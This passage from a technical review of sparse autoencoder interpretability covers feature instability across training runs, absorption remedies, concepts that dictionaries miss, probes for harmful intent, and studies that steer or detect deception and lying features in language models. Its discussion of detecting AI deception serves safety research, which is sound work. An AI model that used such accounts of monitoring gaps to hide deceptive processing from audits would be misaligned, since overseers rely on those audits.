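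Counting matches with a similarity cutoff can therefore miss structure that two runs share, and it can also count a feature as stable when its boundaries depend on the seed. If a model encoded degrees of deception along a curve, from tactful omission to fraud, two runs might both have a feature labelled "deception" that starts at a different point on the curve in each run.

### Tiling, capture and dilution

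Whether an SAE uses three features or eight to represent a circle depends partly on how many are available for it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. As they added features, the SAEs covered the circle with more and narrower features, a pattern called *tiling*. The total loss kept falling slightly, and these gains could continue until the circle had dozens of features.

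Because of the L1 penalty, extra features help even after the reconstruction is good. To rebuild a point halfway between two neighbouring features on a circle of radius one, their values must add up to $1/\cos(\theta/2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This sum, and therefore the penalty, shrinks by less and less as features are added, from 1.41 with four evenly spaced features to 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24.

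Michaud and colleagues worry that tiling could use up the dictionary. If the gain from an extra tile fades more slowly than properties become rare, an SAE usually does best to use a new feature as another tile on a common manifold. In one simulation with a single such manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million distinct properties. They don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, their SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off early. Real manifolds may be more like that.

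Bhalla and colleagues contrast tiling with *capture*, in which a small, fixed group of features spans the whole space containing the manifold. These features all fire on every point and none is specific to one value, so in the time-of-day example none would mean "noon". Tiling can take two forms. In *shattering*, each feature responds to its own patch, so one tends not to fire when another does. In *dilution*, many redundant features fire on each point, some specific to a value and some not.

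In a synthetic test with several kinds of manifold, capture worked best at an L0 of about four, meaning about four features were active per input. A lower L0 led to shattering and a higher one to dilution. In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution, with some features covering a whole manifold and others covering only part of one.

They also prove that capture follows if the reconstruction is good, a matching group of features exists, and no two directions in the dictionary are too similar. For a manifold in a plane, the similarity must stay below 1/3. Eight features evenly spaced around a circle have a similarity of 0.71 to their neighbours, so a tiled dictionary doesn't meet this condition. Even perfect capture determines only the plane, and a pair of perpendicular features can have any orientation within it.

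Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that different seeds may divide up the same shape in different but equally valid ways, so instability between runs needn't be a failure. If so, runs that learn different individual features should still learn features that occupy the same space.

### Unstable features in recurring subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues compared unstable features across runs in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. In each run, these features occupied an effective 59–65% of the activation space's dimensions, compared with 80–81% for the stable features. The main dimensions of one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features nearly as well as the other run's own dimensions did.

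This subspace is much bigger than the plane of a circle. GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, so 59% is about 450. Even a random subspace of that size would contain 59% of the squared length of an average direction, so some overlap is inevitable. Gerasimov and colleagues found more specific evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run. It did about as well in other runs, with an F1 of around 0.7. Unstable features evidently tend to lie in the same region of activation space across runs, even though their individual directions change.

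They also built a synthetic version in which the cause was known. It had 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of them in one plane, and each activation was the sum of eight directions. The 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The result supports the idea that a crowded low-dimensional space makes individual features unstable. The mechanism can't be a simple rotation of evenly spaced features, because four evenly spaced directions in a plane are enough to give any direction in that plane a match above 0.7. The SAEs' features must have been bunched together or pointed partly outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say only that shared subspaces can produce instability like that in GPT-2, and that some unstable features may have other causes.

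The circle example is also a reason to doubt *stable* features, since some might be shifted tiles that happen to pass the cutoff. Activation data from Lim and colleagues make this unlikely for most of them. In the eight-feature example with the largest shift, a feature would overlap equally with two counterparts, and its firing would correlate at about 0.4 with each. The matched features in Lim and colleagues' data instead correlated strongly with the best match and hardly at all with the second-best. The correlation with the best match was highest, at 0.95, in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, where shifted tiles would be most likely.

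Most of the stable features therefore seem to have a true counterpart in the other run. But the correlations are medians, so a minority of features could still be shifted tiles, which one would expect among features for graded properties.

### Every SAE design assumes a geometry

Comparing seeds can't reveal an error that all runs share. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every SAE design has such an error built in, because the encoder limits the shape of the region in which a feature can fire. If that shape doesn't match how the model arranges a concept, no feature can fire on exactly that concept.

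With ReLU and JumpReLU, a feature fires on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from everything else. With TopK, a feature fires only if its value is among the $k$ largest, so the region where it fires is a set of wedges spreading out from the centre. This suits concepts that differ in direction, even when no single flat boundary separates them. But TopK's fixed L0 assumes that all concepts have the same number of dimensions, which ReLU and JumpReLU don't assume.

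Hindupur and colleagues trained all three designs on synthetic data and on activations from real models, and found that each design missed concepts that violated its assumptions. They conclude that switching from one design to another can reveal some concepts and hide others.

The circle shows the difference between a flat boundary and a wedge. A flat boundary can select an arc of the circle if every point is the same distance from the centre. If the distances vary, the same boundary includes a wide range of angles among the distant points and none of the near ones, whereas a wedge still selects the same angles at every distance. This may be why the ReLU SAEs trained by Michaud and colleagues stopped tiling the circle once the distances varied, and a TopK SAE might have continued to tile it.

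Concepts that matter for safety may well violate these assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that truth can be encoded in one dimension and that refusing a request involves several, including one for role-play and one for hypothetical stories. If deception also involves several dimensions, a TopK dictionary might have too few active features to represent it fully, and retraining with new seeds could produce the same incomplete "deception" feature every time.

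## Can training be changed to give stable features?

Training rewards splitting and absorption, and many different dictionaries score about equally well. Researchers have tried to correct both problems by adding constraints, which have clearly reduced absorption. Their effect on run-to-run stability is harder to judge, because it is easy to make two runs agree without making either more accurate.

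### Protecting the general feature

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest might contain the first 2,000 features, the next the first 8,000, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from the features outside it, so the main part of the loss is a sum of errors:

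$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes.

The earlier example of dogs and other animals shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the "animal" feature belongs to the small dictionary and the "dog" feature only to the large one. If the animal feature is inactive on a dog token, the small dictionary has no other feature to represent the dog, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. With an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, absorption reduces the penalty on that token by only about $0.59\lambda$, so it now lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7.

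This protection works only if some dictionary contains the general feature without the specific one. In a toy experiment, Bussmann and colleagues drew new dictionary sizes at random at each training step, so the boundaries between the nested dictionaries kept changing. Their synthetic data had a tree of properties, each of which could occur only if its parent did. In an ordinary SAE, the parent features stopped firing when their children fired. The nested SAE kept the parents active and recovered the true directions with little overlap. A possible side effect is that the inner dictionaries merge correlated properties, since they are small and Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that small dictionaries do this.

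Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep a single dictionary and add a penalty that they calculate over a whole batch of tokens. For each feature $i$, they find the feature $j$ with the most similar decoder direction. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be their cosine similarity, or zero if it is negative, and let $z_i$ list the values of feature $i$ across the batch. The penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_{ij}^2\,\bigl(\lVert z_i \rVert + \lVert z_j \rVert\bigr)$$

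where $\lVert z \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares. Take a batch with two dogs and eight other animals. If "animal" and "dog" are separate features, the bracket is $\sqrt{10} + \sqrt{2}$, about 4.58. If "dog" has fully absorbed "animal", it is $\sqrt{8} + \sqrt{4}$, about 4.83. An L1 penalty has the opposite preference, 12 for the separate features and 10.8 for the absorbed ones. The weight $\rho^2$ reinforces the effect, because it is zero for the two separate directions and 0.5 after absorption.

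However, the bracket doesn't grow steadily. In this batch, it falls slightly until the dog feature has absorbed a third of the animal direction, then rises. Jin and colleagues checked 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained dictionaries and found that 88% were past the corresponding threshold.

They compared designs on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and five runs of each design, and measured absorption on first letters:

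| Design | Absorption | Similarity to nearest feature | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.19 | 0.960 |
| BatchTopK with C2R | 6.6% | 0.10 | 0.963 |

The output score is 1 if replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Jin and colleagues recommend C2R because it reduces absorption without hurting reconstruction. But nesting lowered this score by only about 0.002 and removed more absorption than C2R, so a user worried mainly about missed cases might prefer nesting. The evidence that C2R reduces splitting is weaker, because the average number of features per letter fell from 1.10 to 1.04, a smaller difference than the variation among the BatchTopK runs.

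Much of C2R's benefit may also come from keeping decoder directions apart. An earlier design, OrtSAE, penalizes similar directions regardless of how features fire across a batch, and its absorption was 8.2%, within the run-to-run variation of C2R's. Any such penalty could be a problem for graded properties, because it would push apart neighbouring features on a circle even if the model uses the circle. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress legitimate features with moderately similar directions.

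None of this shows that the same features return in another run. The five runs measure only how much the benchmark scores vary. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) point out in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features across runs.

### Should consistency be a priority?

Song and colleagues think that researchers should report run-to-run consistency as routinely as reconstruction error. Their proposed measure is the average similarity of features after one-to-one matching. For two dictionaries with directions $a_i$ and $b_i$,

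$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_{\pi(i)} \rangle|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\, \lVert b_{\pi(i)} \rVert}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing the features. A score of 1 means that the two dictionaries contain the same directions, apart from order, sign and length. (The name stands for "pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient".)

Some of their arguments for stable features are practical. If features were stable across runs, researchers could reuse and refine old labels instead of labeling each new dictionary from scratch. Stability also matters when a company publishes a dictionary but keeps the training data private, because outsiders can't use the data to check whether a feature was an accident of one run. And people who steer a model with a feature, or delete a feature to remove a concept, already assume that the feature is well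 defined.

Paulo and Belrose have suggested treating SAE features as a useful decomposition, though not necessarily the only one. Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept that exploring a single run has value, but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measured stability. Others consider individual features less important than the larger mechanisms built from them. Song and colleagues answer that a mechanism is hard to verify if its components change from run to run.

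This is convincing for labels that people plan to reuse, but less convincing as a demand on every dictionary, because two runs that divide up a circle in different but equally valid ways would fail on PW-MCC. Song and colleagues leave looser measures, such as whether two runs span the same subspace, to future work.

### Runs that start in the same place

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, try to stabilise features by tying them to the data. Every decoder direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In practice, they average a fixed set of reference points, the cluster centres that k-means finds in the activations. A relaxed version lets each direction move a limited distance from these averages. In tests on image models, they reported better agreement between runs with no loss of reconstruction quality.

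Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the agreement. Every archetypal run began with its decoder directions set to the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison had random starts. To separate the two effects, Brzozowski and Chung also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the shared start. On Pythia-160M they found:

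| Design | Start | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.200 | 94% |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.170 | 76% |
| TopK | Shared | 0.112 | 91% |

The distance is one minus the average similarity of matched features. When the runs shared a starting point, the ordinary SAE was more stable than the archetypal one and reconstructed the activations much better. The same ranking held for an image model.

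Brzozowski and Chung then gave the archetypal SAEs random starts too. Over 50 million tokens, the distance between two archetypal runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35, while the distance between ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17. (This test matched each feature to its nearest neighbour, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the table.) They therefore distinguish *stability*, where two finished runs agree, from *stabilization*, where runs with different starts move towards the same solution. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

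They also found a problem with how researchers measure similarity. A model's activations often share a large average vector, and directions that all contain it look alike whatever else they encode. Subtracting this vector reduced the average similarity between Pythia's cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002. The experiments covered only one language model layer and one class of images (rabbits), without a search for better settings, so the archetypal constraint may still help elsewhere. But the published evidence for its stability doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point.

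A similar caution applies to Martin-Linares and Ling's method, which trains a nested SAE, keeps the features that contribute most to the model's predictions, and carries their encoder directions unchanged into the next round. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report that 197 of about 65,000 features survived these rounds. Those features may well be useful, but the rounds are not independent runs, because each later round reuses encoder directions from the one before.

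### Fewer features, better codes or a pool of runs

Jedryszek and Crook propose a simple remedy: adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss, a standard way of favouring small weights. They trained TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia-70M from three seeds. With this penalty, the share of live features that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%, counting a feature only if both its encoder and decoder matched.

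Most of the dictionary died during training with the penalty, leaving only 1,699 live features at $k = 40$. About 600 features therefore recurred, compared with at most 330 without the penalty, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same ones, but they did not train one. Their baseline was also unusually poor. The penalty raised the share of features with a close decoder match in another run from under 10% to about 50%, but Lim and colleagues got 64% from ordinary TopK training on nearly the same model, with a dictionary half the size.

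The penalty also seemed to make features better at steering. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, as judged by a language model that compared the steered text with the feature's label. However, the 13.0% covers only the 185 of 300 sampled features that received a valid label. If the other 115 had all failed, the rate would have been 8%.

The identifiable SAEs of Nelson and colleagues show that repeatability can conflict with other goals. On Pythia-160M, the version whose only change was to add negative feature values was the most repeatable, but it scored 0.33 at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier, compared with 0.38 for TopK. The full version preserved the model's predictions best but scored only 0.29 on that test. The researchers note that the test sets features to zero, which may favour TopK because zero there clearly means "absent".

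Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, drop the encoder altogether and return to classical sparse coding. For each activation, they search for the set of non-negative feature values $a$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Da - b \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

where the columns of $D$ are the decoder directions and $b$ is the decoder's constant term. The penalty makes the values too small, so they keep the selected features and recalculate their values without it. They then update the directions, with an extra penalty when two features that fire together are too similar, and repeat the whole cycle.

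On synthetic data, sparse coding recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those where some directions were far more common than others. An ordinary TopK SAE found directions with an average similarity of 0.98 to the true ones when there were 3,072 equally common directions in 768 dimensions, but only 0.18 when there were 12,288.

The gains on real models were smaller. Across two language models and two image models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84, about 18% higher than the average of six SAE designs but only 2% higher than the best of them. Agreement between runs on feature values for the same inputs improved more, by 13% over the best design. Reconstruction and detection of known concepts were about as good as with ordinary SAEs. The main drawback is extra computation, because the method replaces a single pass through the encoder with a search.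 Choi and colleagues haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

Sparse coding doesn't prevent splitting either. In a small dictionary for an image model, one feature responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large had six related features, including ones for fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. Choi and colleagues reasonably see this as finer detail, but the features still depend on the size of the dictionary.

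Gerasimov and colleagues combine features from several training runs without changing the training itself. They pool the features, remove near-duplicates, estimate how often each feature reappears, and build a new dictionary from the 16,384 most reproducible ones. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and did about as well on standard benchmarks. Since the source runs had different random starts, their agreement is real evidence of stabilization. But the method tends to exclude rare features, which might include one for genuine attempts to deceive.

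### Reliable is not the same as valid

Agreement between seeds is evidence of reliability, in the sense used for psychological tests, but a reliable measurement can still be invalid. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high, for example, is consistent but wrong. To infer from agreement between seeds that a feature matches something in the model, we need some reason to think that the runs don't all share the same error.

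SAE runs share errors because they minimise the same loss. If a feature for "animals except dogs" lowers that loss, every run may learn it, and the matching score between runs will be very high. Choi and colleagues saw a related effect when they removed the penalty on similar features. For one image model, the similarity between runs rose from 0.78 to 0.85, even though 5,564 of the 12,288 features were now near-duplicates of others.

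Disagreement between runs can also be misleading. In a synthetic test by Song and colleagues, dictionaries of 160 features recovered 80 true directions with a similarity of 0.95, but agreed with each other at only 0.77. Because of the spare features, each run had several good candidates for the same direction, and the one selected varied between runs.

Still, agreement between dictionaries had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions across Choi and colleagues' synthetic settings and methods. They recommend agreement as a supplementary measure for real models, but say it doesn't establish recovery. Their synthetic data contained no curved properties, so the correlation doesn't show whether agreement goes with recovery for those.

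Interventions on the model provide evidence that doesn't depend on agreement. C2R did better than ordinary TopK and BatchTopK, and about as well as Matryoshka, when Jin and colleagues removed misleading correlations or tried to disrupt one classifier without affecting others. Jedryszek and Crook's steering results also provide such evidence, with the reservation about unlabelled features. With any intervention, though, a nearby direction might have had the same effect.

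Remedies for absorption have the best support, because researchers could test them in a real model against a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. For run-to-run stability, researchers have so far had known answers only in synthetic data.

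## Which concepts get no feature at all?

A dictionary can lack a feature for a concept even when the model's answers clearly show knowledge of it. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, with 34 million features, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

A concept can end up without a feature for four reasons. It may be too rare in the SAE's training text, or that text may come from the wrong source. The SAE may have too few features to include the concept, or the concept may lie in a part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

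A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But someone who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing.

### How common does a concept have to be?

Templeton and colleagues looked for a concept's feature by giving the model a phrase that ended with the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet labeled each feature, and a human rater judged whether the label was specific to the concept. A label about mid-20th-century physicists that mentioned Feynman only as an example did not count. This procedure misses any feature that ranks below fifth or has a poor label, so the dictionary may cover somewhat more than 60% of the boroughs.

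They also studied 100–200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruit and vegetables. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common names nearly always had a feature, and rare ones mostly didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature at a frequency slightly below

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}}$$

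where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of live features, those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. For their three dictionaries, the formula gives these estimates:

| Total features | Never fired in the sample | Live features | Even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | Once per 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Once per 2.7 million tokens |
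| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | Once per 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest but represents concepts only about 11 times rarer. To have an even chance of including a feature for a concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens, a dictionary would need about 100 million live features. If 65% of features died again, it would need nearly 290 million in total.

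Many public dictionaries are far smaller. For a dictionary with 16,384 live features, the formula gives a threshold of once per 16,000 tokens, or about six times in a 100,000-token novel. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates far below the sizes that Templeton and colleagues tested, and they used only one model and one SAE design.

They also chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. Counting how often deception occurs is much harder, because most lies don't contain the word "deception" and many passages that contain it aren't deceptive.

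### Competition for features

Common concepts get features first because of the training loss. Michaud and colleagues consider a simplified dictionary in which one feature is enough to represent each property. When a property is present, it adds 1 to the loss in reconstruction error if it has no feature, or a sparsity penalty of $\lambda$ if it has one. If property $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, giving it a feature therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. With $N$ features, the loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most common properties has one.

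This fits the measured threshold if frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The rarest property to get a feature then has a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues also speculate about this connection.

Real dictionaries can devote many features to one common concept. Suppose a city is mentioned 50 times as often as a London borough. A new feature for the borough might remove an error of 1 from each mention, while an extra feature for the city removes only 0.1. The extra city feature still reduces the total error five times as much. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary and eleven narrower ones in their largest, yet the largest had no identifiable feature for about 40% of London's boroughs. Tiling a common manifold can use up features in the same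 way.

About 22 million features in the largest dictionary never fired in the sample, so the dictionary had not run out of features. Some of these may have been rare rather than unused. A feature that fires once per 12 million tokens on average has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features.

Rare properties can go without a feature even in a dictionary with room for them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using synthetic activations made from 3,200 properties, each with a known direction in a 100-dimensional space. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the correct L0 of 20. When all the properties were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, it recovered only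 43%, almost all of them among the most common.

Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered 7–9% of the properties when frequencies were unequal. They recovered almost none even when frequencies were equal, so rarity doesn't fully explain their failure. With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, which didn't show that most of the properties were missing.

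### Dictionaries trained on the wrong text

A concept that is rare in one kind of text may be common in another. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency mattered more in the SAE's training text or in the model's, because the two were very similar. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, separated these effects by training two SAEs on the same model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a large general collection that includes web text, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

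They then tried to rebuild the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations at the end of harmful and harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues had earlier linked this direction to the model's refusals. They had to combine more than 32 Pile features to approximate the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did.

The chat dictionary's most important feature for this task fired at the end of harmful requests. One of the Pile dictionary's top three features fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile dictionary also had a feature for references to harm, which fired on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues think the dictionaries differ because the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but few harmful requests to a chatbot.

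The usual scores barely reflected this difference. On chat text, the Pile dictionary still explained 75% of the variance, compared with 81% for the chat dictionary.

Kissane and colleagues also trained a dictionary on chat text using the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. It reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary did, even though the Pile dictionary was trained on the chat model's activations. The choice of text therefore mattered more than the choice of model. They tested only one small model family. They also trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so some of the difference could be due to the seed. But both dictionaries trained on chat text beat the Pile one, so the seed probably doesn't explain the whole result.

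Kissane and colleagues cite similar evidence from dictionaries for other specialized subjects, including Jacob Drori's work on mathematics and biology. They also cite an experiment at Anthropic in which adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix led the dictionary to learn more features related to that subject.

Changing the training text can take much less compute than enlarging the dictionary. If the threshold formula holds, raising a concept's frequency from once per 100 million tokens to once per million helps as much as having 100 times as many live features. But someone has to know about the concept beforehand and have text that contains it. If a model deceived people in an unanticipated way, nobody would know which examples to add.

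### What the reconstruction leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error, the vector $x - \hat{x}$, of public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the activation. On new tokens, it predicted about half of the error's variance, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% between dictionaries. Predicting only the size of the error was easier, with 70–95% of its variance explained. Larger dictionaries had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

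The linearly predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes properties that a larger dictionary would learn. The rest, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when L0 was fixed. If that trend continues, larger dictionaries will not remove this error.

They trained one new SAE on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part, to test whether the nonlinear part contained more features. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features had somewhat less accurate labels. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer properties that an SAE could learn. Leaving out either part worsened the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both matter to the model.

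The nonlinear error is also hard to interpret as a set of missing concepts. The activation $x$ is a linear function of itself, so any part of $x - \hat{x}$ that is nonlinear in $x$ must come from the SAE's output, $\hat{x}$. The nonlinear error may therefore reflect how SAEs encode the properties they have learned, as well as which properties they lack.

### When a probe finds what the features miss

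A probe can search the error for particular concepts, which Engels and colleagues did not do. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this for harmful intent, meaning that a user asks for help with something harmful. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on similar prompts and on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including harmful requests in unfamiliar forms and harmless requests that looked harmful.

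An ordinary linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on similar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a probe using a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

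The original dictionaries were trained on the chat model's activations on ordinary text presented as user prompts, so they might have lacked concepts specific to chat. Smith and colleagues trained them further on conversations that included the model's own replies, which closed about half of the gap to the ordinary probe. Training new dictionaries entirely on such conversations worked no better.

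These results alone don't establish that the dictionaries lacked a feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues list other possible explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, or the SAE may have learned the right concepts in a distorted form. Features for accidental patterns in the prompts may also have been as easy for the probe to use as features for the real concept.

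In an online discussion of the results, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that sparse probes don't test whether a dictionary is complete. He said that even if an SAE broke activations into understandable parts with nothing missing, a probe limited to a few of those parts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts. He left open whether the SAEs were at fault or harmful intent was not a true concept for the model.

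In another DeepMind experiment, which avoids Marks's objection, Smith and colleagues gave a probe the SAE's whole reconstruction instead of a few features. On unfamiliar prompts, its AUROC was 0.048 lower than the ordinary probe's, or 0.039 lower with the further-trained dictionary. On familiar prompts, the gap was only about 0.002. The SAE had therefore discarded some relevant information, or at least made it harder for a linear probe to use.

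Broader comparisons also favour ordinary probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks using Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers varied the amount of data, the balance between classes and the number of wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for SAE probes. In a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, four simpler methods beat the SAE, including an ordinary probe and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

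*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich et al., 2025) compared ordinary probes with SAE features at detecting whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. The probes did better on the kinds of question used in training, while the features performed inconsistently on other kinds. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which ordinary probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. As a partial exception, an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse found that SAE features did slightly better when the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

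A good probing score doesn't show that the dictionary has a feature for the concept either. Korznikov and colleagues held some SAE weights at or near random values throughout training, and these SAEs scored 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

### Searching for concepts nobody has named

Peng and colleagues, who defend SAEs as tools for discovery, attribute the probe results partly to the information lost in an SAE's reconstruction. An ordinary probe can use all the information in the original activation. But training a probe requires choosing a concept first. A researcher who asks what predicts a speaker's party in speeches to Congress wants a list of candidate concepts, which an ordinary probe can't produce.

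The concepts can be familiar. A researcher who understands surprise, for example, may not know that it predicts how many people click on a headline.

While preparing its data, the DeepMind team found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and that only the harmless prompts included questions. Removing such patterns presumably helped the ordinary probe too, so the comparison slightly understates what the SAE contributed. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal such accidental patterns.

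The argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is convincing when any good answer is enough. If one feature predicts which headlines get clicks, the researcher has learned something, even if the dictionary missed five others. The researcher can also train the dictionary on headlines, where the relevant concepts are common. In a safety audit, people also want to know which concepts the model lacks. If a search for a dangerous concept finds nothing, the model may lack the concept or the dictionary may have missed it.

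Marks describes another use, for cases where people know which concept they are looking for but have no data that isolates it. For example, a model might answer a question with what it takes to be true or with what it expects the user to believe. The two answers are the same in most examples that people can check, so a probe trained on those examples could learn either concept. Separate features for the two concepts would distinguish them without labelled examples. But if cases where the answers differ are also rare in the dictionary's training text, the dictionary is unlikely to have learned those features.

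## Which claims about model minds rest on labelled features?

Researchers have used labelled features to support claims about lying, planning and consciousness in language models. Each claim combines a measured fact about some directions in the model with a name for them. If the dictionary has split or absorbed the feature, the fact may still hold even though the name is wrong.

Four studies cover a range of such claims. Templeton and colleagues linked features in Claude 3 Sonnet to secrecy and honesty. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues argued that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, plans its rhymes in advance. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt steered deception and role-play features in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and recorded how often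 the model claimed to be conscious. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues looked for features that change when a prompt tells a model to lie.

Lindsey and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, a close relative of the SAE. It replaces a model's neurons with sparse features that approximate what the neurons compute, and a feature in one layer can contribute to later layers.

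| Study | Claim | Dictionary | Features used | Other dictionaries tested for the claim | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Features for secrecy, inner conflict and honesty affect whether Claude lies | ReLU SAE, about 1 million features | Single features | None reported, though they trained two larger SAEs | Fixed a feature at 2 or 5 times its maximum |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude picks a rhyme before writing the line | Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | Groups assembled by hand | None reported | Suppressed some planned words and injected others |
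| Berg and colleagues | Llama's denials of consciousness may be role-play | SAE from the company Goodfire | Six features, alone and in groups of 2–4 | None reported | Added or subtracted the features' directions |
| Long and colleagues | A few features separate honest from deceptive processing | Gemma Scope, 16,384 features per layer; Llama Scope, about 128,000 | Averages over all features, then single features | One per model, with different designs | None |

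Long and colleagues used two SAE designs, but on different models, so they could not separate the effect of the design from that of the model.

### Secrecy and the forgotten word

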